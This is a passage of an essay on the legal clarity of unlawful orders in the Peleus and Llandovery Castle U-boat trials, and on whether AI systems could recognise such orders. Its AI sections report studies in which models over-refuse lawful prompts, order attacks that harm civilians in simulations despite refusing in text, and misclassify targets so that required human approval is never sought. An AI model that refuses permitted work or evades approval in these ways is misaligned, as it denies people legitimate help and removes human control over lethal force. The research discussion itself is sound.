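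A real military target would have made more difference to whether the order was plainly unlawful. If someone on a raft had been using a transmitter to guide aircraft to the submarine, the order might still have been unlawful, but not plainly so. Destroying the transmitter might have been lawful even if it killed survivors, and a seaman in the dark could hardly have judged whether those deaths were justified. Eck tried to present his situation as similar, but he had only the thought that rafts could carry signalling equipment.

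If Eck had sailed on, many of the men might still have died, but his crew would have had no plainly unlawful order to refuse. The *Trial of Karl-Heinz Moehle* distinguishes an order not to rescue survivors because rescue would endanger the boat, which is legal, from an order to kill them, which is clearly illegal.

Without any knowledge of survivors, Eck's order would have concerned only debris. His men could not have been expected to refuse it.

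### The hospital ship and the freighter

The nine facts do not include the Llandovery Castle's status as a hospital ship. That status made the torpedoing unlawful, unless the ship was being misused. It was not needed to show that firing on the lifeboats was unlawful, because the crew of an ordinary ship have the same protection once they are adrift.

The Peleus case confirms this. The ship was a Greek tramp steamer of about 8,000 tons, according to the U.S. Naval Institute, and the prosecution in Hamburg did not accuse Eck of sinking it unlawfully. The prosecution did not quite concede that the sinking was lawful, since Eck had torpedoed a merchant ship without warning while the 1936 submarine protocol was in force. But the court tried the shooting as if the Peleus had been a legitimate target, and convicted all five defendants.

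Neither verdict depended on the type of ship that was sunk. If the Llandovery Castle had been a troopship, Patzig would have been entitled to torpedo it but would still have had no right to shell its lifeboats. Sinking the Peleus, had it been a hospital ship, would have been a separate crime from the one for which the British tried Eck.

The Llandovery Castle's status as a hospital ship is still useful evidence. It explains why Patzig wanted no survivors, and it gave Dithmar and Boldt a reason to distrust his next order, because they had just seen him break the Admiralty's instructions. But someone who knew only that case might conclude that the hospital markings were the warning sign, and so see nothing wrong with Eck's order, since the Peleus had none.

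### When the crew are still on the ship

The facts were much harder to see in the case of Helmuth von Ruchteschell, who commanded German armed raiders in the North Atlantic between 1940 and 1942. A British military court in Hamburg tried him in May 1947. The official report is on Legal Tools. Two of the five charges alleged that he had kept firing after a merchant crew had surrendered. The people under fire were still on their ship or climbing into its boats. An armed merchant ship can keep fighting while some of its crew are leaving, so the court had to decide whether the crew had surrendered and whether he could have known it.

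Von Ruchteschell attacked the British ship Davisian in daylight on 10 July 1940. According to the prosecution, his first salvo destroyed the wireless aerial, and after about five minutes of heavy fire he signalled to the captain not to use the radio. The captain stopped his engines and hoisted an answering pennant. The firing continued for another 15 minutes and wounded eight or ten men as they tried to abandon ship. In his log, von Ruchteschell wrote instead that he had ordered his guns to cease fire after seven salvoes, then saw a few men running aft to the ship's gun and fired at it until they went back to their boats.

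The judge advocate asked the officers on the court whether those men might only have been taking shelter. The raider had crossed to the other side of the Davisian and was spraying its deck, which would make anyone run. The court convicted von Ruchteschell on this charge.

The court acquitted von Ruchteschell over the Empire Dawn, which he attacked at night in September 1942. The first salvo set the bridge on fire and wrecked the wireless. The captain signalled with a torch that he was abandoning ship, but the firing continued. It cut the ropes of a lifeboat as the crew lowered it, and several men died. Von Ruchteschell said that he had received no signal and had kept firing to hurry the crew into their boats, because on other ships some men had gone on resisting while the rest left. The Empire Dawn had not stopped or switched on its lights, and it was doubtful whether anyone on the raider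 could have seen a torch against the burning bridge.

The verdicts agree with what two naval experts, one British and one German, told the court about surrender at sea. A surrendering ship stops its engines, answers the attacker's signals and leaves its guns unmanned, while the crew gather amidships and take to the boats. It can show a white flag by day, and at night it should turn on all its lights. The judge advocate added that a captain who deliberately or recklessly made it impossible to signal could not excuse himself by saying that he had seen no signal. Otherwise an attacker could destroy the wireless, sweep the deck with fire and then claim that the ship had not properly surrendered.

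These questions do not arise with men on a raft, who have no engines to stop or gun to abandon and are protected whether or not they signal. It was therefore much harder for von Ruchteschell's gunners than for Eck's to judge their orders. The same order to keep firing at the Davisian could have been lawful before the pennant went up and unlawful a minute later. To tell the difference, a gunner would have had to see the pennant, know what it meant and be sure that nobody was running for the gun.

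Another charge was closer to the Peleus case. A survivor of the Anglo-Saxon, sunk in August 1940, stated in writing that the raider had fired on his party after they had taken to the boats. The defence replied that the shots had passed over their heads towards the ship and that ricochets had misled him. Eck's defence had also disputed what was being fired at. The prosecutor dropped the charge because he could not bring the witness to court and had no other evidence for it.

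The court convicted von Ruchteschell of failing to provide for survivors of the Anglo-Saxon and of a Norwegian tanker, the Beaulieu. Leaving people in the sea can therefore be a crime too, but rarely an obvious one. Both experts said they would not have lowered boats or used searchlights to look for the Beaulieu's crew. The officer who reviewed the verdicts declined to confirm the Beaulieu conviction and reduced the sentence from ten years to seven.

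The log entry on the Anglo-Saxon gives a further reason not to judge an attack by its orders alone. Von Ruchteschell wrote that his anti-aircraft guns made so much noise that the order to cease fire "arrives much too late", so his men were still shooting after he had given a lawful order.

### Eck's order as words

Published accounts of the Peleus trial paraphrase Eck's order differently. In one version, Eck said that he had decided to destroy all the rafts and pieces of wreckage, and had ordered his men to open fire on the rafts. The United Nations War Crimes Commission, in describing Lenz's protest, says that Eck had decided to eliminate all traces of the sinking. Eck contended that he never ordered anyone to kill survivors, according to the ICRC casebook.

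The phrase about traces is more worrying than the one about rafts, because a living sailor who can describe the submarine is also a trace of the sinking. This may be partly why Lenz objected, although Eck explained the order as a precaution against aircraft.

Someone who had only the words "destroy the rafts and wreckage" would probably think the order lawful. Drifting debris can endanger ships or reveal a position, and there is nothing wrong with shooting at an empty raft. But a raft in mid-ocean usually means that a ship has sunk, and people climb onto rafts to survive, so a careful reader would ask how long the wreckage had been there and whether anyone had checked it. The wording alone would not justify a refusal, and someone who refused every such order would often refuse lawful ones.

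Moehle's briefings to U-boat commanders show how the same phrase can become an order to kill. He read them Dönitz's instruction of September 1942 against rescuing survivors. If they asked what it meant, he gave two examples. In the first, a U-boat in the Bay of Biscay had found five British airmen on a raft, could not take them aboard and sailed on. Moehle said that U-boat Command had severely reprimanded the commander because he should have destroyed the raft, since the airmen would probably be rescued and fight again. In the second, American crews whose ships had been sunk off the Caribbean coast had reached land and gone on to crew new ships. Moehle said the U-boat commanders should have prevented this.

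Nobody could have read the first example as advice about rafts. The Nuremberg tribunal had found Dönitz's instruction ambiguous and gave him the benefit of the doubt on whether he had deliberately ordered the killing of survivors. The report of Moehle's trial reconciles his conviction with that finding by pointing to the examples, which left a reasonable subordinate with only one interpretation. Moehle gave the examples only to commanders who raised questions, so two commanders could have sailed from Kiel in the same week with the same written order and quite different ideas of what it required.

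### What the crew of U-852 could add to the words

Eck's men knew more than the wording of their orders, because they had sunk a ship that same evening. The published accounts do not give the time between the torpedoes and the first machine-gun fire. Since the questioning came in between and the whole episode lasted less than five hours, an hour or two is a reasonable guess.

After a recent sinking, there are probably people on the rafts, though a ship that sinks as quickly as the Peleus may leave nobody alive. A sailor who knew only that a ship had just sunk should have insisted that someone check the rafts before anyone fired. He could still have imagined a lawful way to carry out the order, by searching for survivors first and shooting only at debris that nobody needed.

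The questioning of the ship's third officer rules out that possibility. By the U.S. Naval Institute's account, he came from a raft with two men on it and had to jump back to it afterwards. So when U-852 moved off, at least one raft had living men on it, and the Germans had sent one of them back there. No other vessel had arrived, and an order to destroy the rafts now included the raft these men were on.

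At this point the order became plainly unlawful. A short written summary of what the submarine had done since dusk would have been enough to show this, even to someone who could not see the water. Eck said that he saw nobody on the rafts and thought the men had jumped off. That hardly helps him, because men who jump off a raft in mid-ocean are in the water beside it and will drown if it sinks. Even on his own account, he was ordering his crew to destroy the only things that could keep those men alive.

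The Leipzig judges had reasoned similarly. In the translation quoted by the Nuernberg Military Tribunal, they said that Dithmar and Boldt "quickly found out the facts" by questioning people from the boats.

Seeing human figures in the water would have removed any remaining doubt about a particular burst of fire. According to Halse, Lenz shot at a human form on a piece of wreckage. The sight or sound of survivors mattered most to men who knew nothing of the questioning. The Commission's report does not say whether Schwender was on deck when the third officer came aboard. If he was not, he may have known little more than the text of the order, that they had sunk a ship, and what he could make out in the dark. Halse's claim that Schwender must have known was probably right by the end of the night, but for the first few minutes the case against him is weaker than the case against the officers.

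Lenz had questioned a survivor himself and had more information than any other subordinate is known to have had. This probably helps explain why he was the one who objected. But understanding the order better than most did not stop him from later firing.

### What is known of Patzig's order

The wording of Patzig's order is lost, so it cannot be reconstructed in the same way. None of the men on deck described the firing in court, and the long extracts from the judgment in the B&C Staff Register do not contain the order to fire. Patzig may have given the gunner a direction and a range, or simply pointed.

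The extracts do include the command he gave beforehand, "Ready for submerging", which was harmless in its wording. A submarine that has spent an hour or more on the surface near a sunken ship has good reason to dive, so the men who went below would not have found the command unusual.

The order became suspicious only because the boat then stayed on the surface and Patzig had his best gunner, Meissner, on deck. The judges found that Meissner had remained behind by special order when the others went below, but according to the Morning Post's report in Papers Past, Patzig cruised about for some time and then sent below for him. If the newspaper is right, some of the crew knew before the first shot that their commander wanted a gunner on a boat supposedly about to dive. The two commands make little sense together, though each is ordinary by itself.

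According to the same report, Meissner normally worked the after gun and Dithmar controlled the forward one. Dithmar therefore knew how U-86 usually went into action, and a commander who expected a fight would not normally have sent most of his men below. Dithmar and Boldt would have realized from the cleared deck that Patzig wanted few witnesses. They could not have known from that alone what he was about to do, since a commander might want privacy for other reasons. But they also knew that lifeboats were nearby, that the questioning had produced nothing against the ship, and that Patzig was in serious trouble if the survivors reached England.

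The men below had much less to go on before the firing began. Once they heard the gun, they could work out its target because there was no enemy around and the submarine had not dived. By then it was too late to refuse to take part, because Patzig had asked them only to go below.

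## Whether present AI systems would recognise such an order

The men below deck on U-86 worked out from the sound of the gun that their commander was shelling lifeboats. An AI system would have to reach the same conclusion from cameras, messages and logs. To judge whether the order was unlawful, whatever it then did about it, the system would have to detect the people in the water, determine that they were no longer taking part in the fighting, link the order to their deaths, and weigh any claim of necessity by the commander. Nobody seems to have published a test of all four tasks together, so the evidence comes from separate studies of vision and of legal judgment.

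The roboticist Ronald Arkin made an early case for a machine that could refuse an unlawful order. In the late 2000s he designed an "ethical governor", a program that compares each attack a robot proposes with prohibitions from the laws of war and with the mission's rules of engagement. It releases the weapon only if the mission calls for the attack and no prohibition applies. A programmer could easily add the ban on killing the shipwrecked. But the governor relies on other parts of the robot to describe the scene, and if that description lists six rafts and no people, the governor will not apply the ban.

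### Detecting people in the water

Much of the research on spotting people at sea from the air is about rescue. *Event-Based Person Detection for Maritime UAV Search* (2026) explains that people may fill only a few pixels against the water, and that poor light and rapid camera movement make them harder to detect. It studies event cameras, which register changes in brightness instead of taking whole pictures, but uses signals simulated from existing rescue footage. *Dynamic UAV-based search operations using probabilistic diffusion modeling* (2026) deals with where a drone should look for someone who has fallen overboard. It reports a probability of success above 80% even if the drone starts 20 minutes late, but almost one search in five could still fail, and the method has yet to undergo large field tests.

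Some clearer figures on missed people come from land. *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints* (2026) cites a detector that found 84.0% of the people present, and 78.6% of its alerts were correct. The paper also describes a thermal system that found 38 of 42 hidden people with one false alert. The drone flew at about 35 metres and one metre per second, and the system needed people to keep still and be warmer than their surroundings. Trees would not hide men on a raft, but waves would keep them moving, and warm water near the equator would reduce the thermal contrast.

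If a detector with 84% recall missed each of three men on a raft independently, it would overlook all three only about four times in a thousand (0.16³ ≈ 0.004). In practice the same darkness and spray would hide all of them, and so would the raft itself, because Liossis and the men with him were pressing themselves into its hollow. Rescuers can tolerate more mistakes than a gun crew because they can fly over again. If a gun crew treats "no person detected" as permission to fire, a single miss can kill everyone on the raft.

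General-purpose AI models would be more useful than a simple detector because they can combine a picture with an order and a log. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 of them on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a photograph have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The researchers wrote the questions in groups of four close variants, and also calculated how often a model would answer all four correctly on four tries each. On that measure, the same five models averaged 85.8%. On the visual groups, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 90.2% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 62.4%.

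Visual mistakes made up 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text. These results overstate everyday error rates, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had already got wrong. But some of the errors, such as misjudging partly hidden objects, would matter at sea. More than half the counting errors were off by one. That would usually be harmless, because an order to sink a raft with three men on it is just as unlawful if the system counts two, but it would be dangerous if the system counts nobody on a raft that holds one man.

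Having a second model check the first would help less than one might expect, because Kelly and colleagues found that different models tended to fail on the same questions. In one group of four question variants about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, although they had little trouble with the other three.

Models do worse on other visual tests. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), which contains 2,876 questions that people can solve, the best of eight models reached 65.6% even with three tries at each question. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) sets tasks that require looking over a picture piece by piece, such as counting connected shapes. GPT-5.5 solved 9 of 85, while people averaged 96.1%. The models that lead Kelly's ranking are newer and may do better. Still, searching a dark sea for heads is more like these tasks than like naming a familiar object.

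In both the Llandovery Castle and Peleus cases, an AI system with a record of the questioning could have told from it that there were survivors, without having to spot them in images. In the American strike of September 2025, people who watched the video could see two men on the hull, and a leading model would probably have seen them too.

### Judging that they are out of the fight

The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2015) argued in *Twenty Seconds to Comply* that recognising surrender is a hard problem for robots, partly because a machine has to notice a gesture and work out what the person means by it. He thinks it may still be ethical to use a weapon that cannot recognise surrender if it hits its target shortly after launch, since people then have little time to surrender. He expects weapons with a high degree of autonomy, or a long interval between release and impact, to remain controversial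 until they can recognise surrender reliably. Eck was at the scene for about five hours and Bradley's command had about 45 minutes, so neither could have used a short interval as an excuse.

Shipwreck ought to be easier to recognise than surrender because it depends on a person's situation rather than his intentions. *Targeting people* (2019), a policy note by the British non-profit Article 36, lists the two separately. A system that could tell that a man was clinging to wreckage in the open sea would not have to interpret his waving. Its designers could lose this advantage by training it to look for white flags and raised hands. Bradley reportedly made a similar mistake when he looked for a "two-arm surrender".

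The system would still have to rule out hostile acts. Critics of autonomous weapons argue that machines cannot recognise the subtle cues that distinguish active fighters from people who are out of the fight. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) sets out this objection, although it views the weapons more favourably. The objection is strong for a ship like the Davisian, whose crew might have been running for a gun or for cover. It is weaker for the Peleus, because men lying on a raft with no visible weapon give few subtle cues to misread.

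Language models are fairly good at this kind of judgment when someone describes the facts to them. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions about the American law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. The listed average scores range from 81.1% to 95.4%, compared with about 33% for guessing among three options. Models were better at identifying facts, such as signs of hostile intent, than at weighing competing values. They also scored lower on the treatment of detainees and prisoners, the category closest to people hors de combat. Johns and colleagues warn that their test does not measure how models handle uncertain sensor data, which would be the main problem at night.

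### Linking the order to their deaths

Eck's order mentioned rafts and wreckage but not the men. The best-known test of whether models refuse requests that breach the laws of war uses prompts that state the violation openly. For *From Rogue to Safe AI*, Mavi, Găitan and Coronado (2025) wrote 322 prompts based on the ICRC's list of 161 customary rules and gave them to eight models. Mistral Large refused 88.8%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused all of them, and the other six fell in between. One prompt asked which tactics would best terrorise a population into submission, a request that is plainly wrong even to a reader who knows nothing about the scene. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) makes the same criticism, describing the violations as overt and the refusals as encouraging but fragile.

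Rewording a request can change the result. One of the prompts asked for a drone program that would find hospitals and call a function to launch a missile. The models objected, but some still supplied part of the code. A system that only had to recognise the request as unlawful would have passed that test. Mavi and colleagues also cite research in which models answered harmful requests that were written in the past tense or contained technical terms. That is more worrying here, because military orders are full of technical terms.

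No published test seems to use an order like Eck's, which was harmless in its wording but criminal in the circumstances. The ICRC's rules forbid attacks on people who are hors de combat, so some of the 322 prompts probably dealt with such attacks. But those prompts were single requests with no account of earlier events.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *WARBENCH*, came closer to testing this by asking nine models to plan operations in 136 scenarios based on conflicts since 1945. They removed the names of countries and places, and gave the models military reasons to do things that the law restricts. Claude Opus 4.6 complied with the law 92.0% of the time, and Llama-3.2-3B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, 31.0%. The models that identified more of the legal limits also broke fewer of them, and Li and colleagues conclude that most violations came from failing to notice a limit rather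 than from ignoring it. The correlation is weak evidence for this, because a better model will tend to do better at both identifying limits and obeying them.

One of the answers they print supports their conclusion, however. The model DeepSeek-V3.2 had to reopen a road past an enemy-held building that shared a courtyard with a crowded maternity hospital. It discussed proportionality and forbade its tanks to fire explosive shells at the building, because the building might collapse onto the hospital. It then told its snipers to shoot at fuel cans on the enemy's vehicles. Li and colleagues point out that some of those vehicles were in the courtyard, so the fires and explosions would probably have caused the deaths that the restriction on the tanks was meant to prevent. Much like Eck's order, which named the rafts and not the men, the model's instruction to shoot at fuel cans did not mention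 the patients.

A model can also refuse to discuss a crime and then choose to commit one in a simulation. GPT-4o refused almost 99% of the prompts in the study by Mavi and colleagues. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested it and two other models in 90 simulated crises, in which they played governments and chose military actions. All three models attacked civilian objects, at breach rates from 16.7% to 66.7%, and the average civilian harm they accepted rose between the early and late turns. A model judging other people's orders might do better than one playing to win, but Drinkall's results are a reason not to treat a high refusal rate as proof that a model will notice unlawful attacks.

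The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has a related worry about autonomous weapons, which its current position paper (ICRC, 2026) describes as weapons that strike in response to sensor readings and a "generalized target profile". Their users therefore cannot know in advance who or what the weapons will hit, and the ICRC wants states to agree binding prohibitions and restrictions. Eck's order was close to such a profile because it described a class of objects to destroy and made no exception for objects with people on them.

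A leading model would probably recognise Eck's order if it also had a short written account of the evening, including the questioning of the ship's officer. It would then need to make only a short inference from the text, which the best current models do well. In tests by Kelly and colleagues, three models answered about 89% of the groups on reasoning and language correctly on every try.

A test of this should change the names, the ships and the century, because models may have been trained on accounts of these famous trials, and success on the original cases would prove little. It should also include a second version of each case, identical except that the crew has searched the rafts and found them empty. In 8% of the wrong answers that Kelly and colleagues recorded, the model had answered a familiar version of the question and missed a changed detail, or had accepted a false premise. A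 model trained on accounts of the Peleus trial could similarly miss the change and condemn a lawful order to sink empty rafts.

### Weighing a claimed necessity

None of these studies tests whether adding a plea of necessity to an unlawful order changes the model's answer. Li and colleagues built military pressure into their scenarios, but they did not run each scenario both with and without it. Disproportionate force was the most common breach they found, at 38% of the total. The strongest models made most of their errors in subtle cases, for example by misjudging proportionality when several military aims competed.

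Some of the questions that Stevenson put to the court in Hamburg would be easy for a current model. Given the boat's speed and the length of the night, it could calculate how much Eck reduced the aircraft's search area by staying for five hours. In Kelly's exam, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 98.3% of the groups on mathematics and step-by-step procedures correctly on every try. Realising that the calculation is needed is harder. Eck cited the lost submarines and the danger from aircraft, and a commander who gives such reasons is unlikely to volunteer the facts that weaken them.

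Models perform badly when many facts are missing. Li and colleagues deleted sentences from their scenarios at random and scored the military quality of the plans from 0 to 1. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 0.84 to 0.74 with 40% of the sentences removed, and to 0.52 with 60% removed. Models that lacked information often fell back on something simple, such as comparing the number of troops on each side, and did not consistently become cautious or ask for more. Contradictory reports did even more damage, because the models tended to rely on one report and ignore the other. These scores measure tactics, not law, but a model judging whether an order was lawful would also face contradictory reports if the commander reported empty rafts and a lookout heard whistles.

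Making a model write out its reasoning raised legal compliance slightly, by an average of 3.8 percentage points across the five models that could do this. Li and colleagues suggest telling a model to list three legal constraints before it recommends anything. For Eck's order, it would be more useful to tell the model to list who might be on the rafts and what else the commander could do.

A model might also reject Eck's plea without weighing it. Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, asked models to help people get around rules that were unjust, absurd or illegitimate, or that allowed a justified exception. The models refused 75.4% of these requests. In 57.5% of cases they discussed why the rule might not deserve obedience, but they generally still declined to help. A model with this habit would rightly reject Eck's excuse, but it would also reject a good excuse from another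 commander. An evaluator could tell whether the model had weighed the plea only by changing the facts, for instance by putting a man on the raft who is using a radio to direct an air attack.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

A recogniser on a warship would judge thousands of lawful orders for every unlawful one. A *false alarm* is a lawful order that it wrongly flags as unlawful. The following numbers are illustrative and do not come from any navy. Suppose that 5 orders in 10,000 are unlawful, and that the system flags 95% of the unlawful orders and 1% of the lawful ones:

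5 × 0.95 = 4.75 true flags

9,995 × 0.01 = 99.95 false alarms

The system would therefore raise about 5 true flags and 100 false ones, and officers who checked them would find an unlawful order about once in 22 times. Many officers would stop checking after a few weeks. For half the flags to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to roughly 0.05%.

In the experiment closest to this one, a small check of models as judges, Li and colleagues gave five models 27 plans and compared their verdicts with those of human experts. Without a checklist, the models wrongly judged between 15.4% and 23.1% of the lawful plans to be unlawful. With a checklist written by military lawyers, the average fell from 20.0% to 6.2%. The published rates fit a sample of 13 lawful and 14 unlawful plans. If that is right, the models missed four to six of the unlawful plans without the checklist and one to three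 with it.

Applying these rates to the same 10,000 orders, and still assuming 95% detection, gives the following results.

| False-alarm rate | Where the rate comes from | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | Needed for about half the flags to be right | 5 | 49% |
| 1% | The illustration | 100 | 4.5% |
| 6.2% | Li and colleagues, with a checklist | 620 | 0.8% |
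| 20.0% | Li and colleagues, judging freely | 1,999 | 0.2% |

The last two rows are too pessimistic for a real ship, because Li and colleagues chose difficult cases and most naval orders are about steering, maintenance or meals. But the 95% is probably too optimistic. A recogniser that has to get four independent steps right, and succeeds at each 95% of the time, will catch only about 81% of the unlawful orders (0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81).

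A system can also refuse every unlawful request by refusing too readily in general. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model with the perfect refusal rate in the study by Mavi and colleagues, answered only 65.5% of the lawful prompts. A short instruction about the laws of war raised this to 94.4%. In the study by Johns and colleagues, no model had a refusal rate above 1.7%, but ordinary military words such as "engage" seemed to trigger some of the refusals. Refusals can also depend more on a conflict's news coverage than on the law. All three commercial models that Li and colleagues tested refused scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, while no model refused any scenario set in the former Soviet Union, although the violence was similar.

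A better way to reduce false alarms is to have the system check fewer orders. Suppose that only 50 of the 10,000 orders are orders to fire on something in the water after a recent sinking, and that all 5 unlawful orders are among them. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the 45 lawful orders would produce a false alarm less than half the time. But someone has to tell the system that a sinking has taken place, and the system would miss any order that is part of a crime but is not an order to fire, such as Patzig's command to make ready for diving.

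### Systems that see one part of the task

Armed forces are unlikely to give a whole task to one system. Geairon (2026) writes in *Deciding under algorithms* that they now use AI mainly before an attack, for planning and choosing targets, and afterwards, for assessing its effects. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* on military AI also covers systems that only support decisions, and warns that these technologies often increase the risks instead of making battlefields safer.

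A modern version of Eck's order might pass through several programs. An image classifier marks eight floating objects as rafts and debris. A planning program receives eight sets of coordinates and an instruction to leave no trace of the sinking. Another program assigns a gun to each object, and a fourth checks the pictures afterwards and reports that seven have sunk. None of them opens the intelligence file containing the interview with the ship's officer. Each program could do its work correctly without receiving any sign that anyone was on the rafts.

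The sailors below deck on U-86 could at least hear the gun, but a program that receives only coordinates has no such clue unless its designers include the earlier events of the night with the task.

Designers might instead add a rule that a human must approve any attack on people. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) explains why this can fail in systems built from AI agents, which divide up a task and carry out the steps themselves. Even if programmers specify exactly when the system must request approval, a language model has to determine whether each case qualifies. If the model classifies the target as wreckage, it will not request approval, and the officer in charge may never learn that the attack needed it.

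A submarine hiding from aircraft cannot rely on a link to a distant data centre, so it might have to carry a small model, compressed to fit the hardware on board. When Li and colleagues compressed Llama-3.2-3B from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers, its legal compliance fell from 31.0% to 7.5%, while its military planning worsened by a smaller proportion. The leading models that might recognise Eck's order from a written account of the evening are much larger, and a submarine in his position would have had trouble connecting to them.
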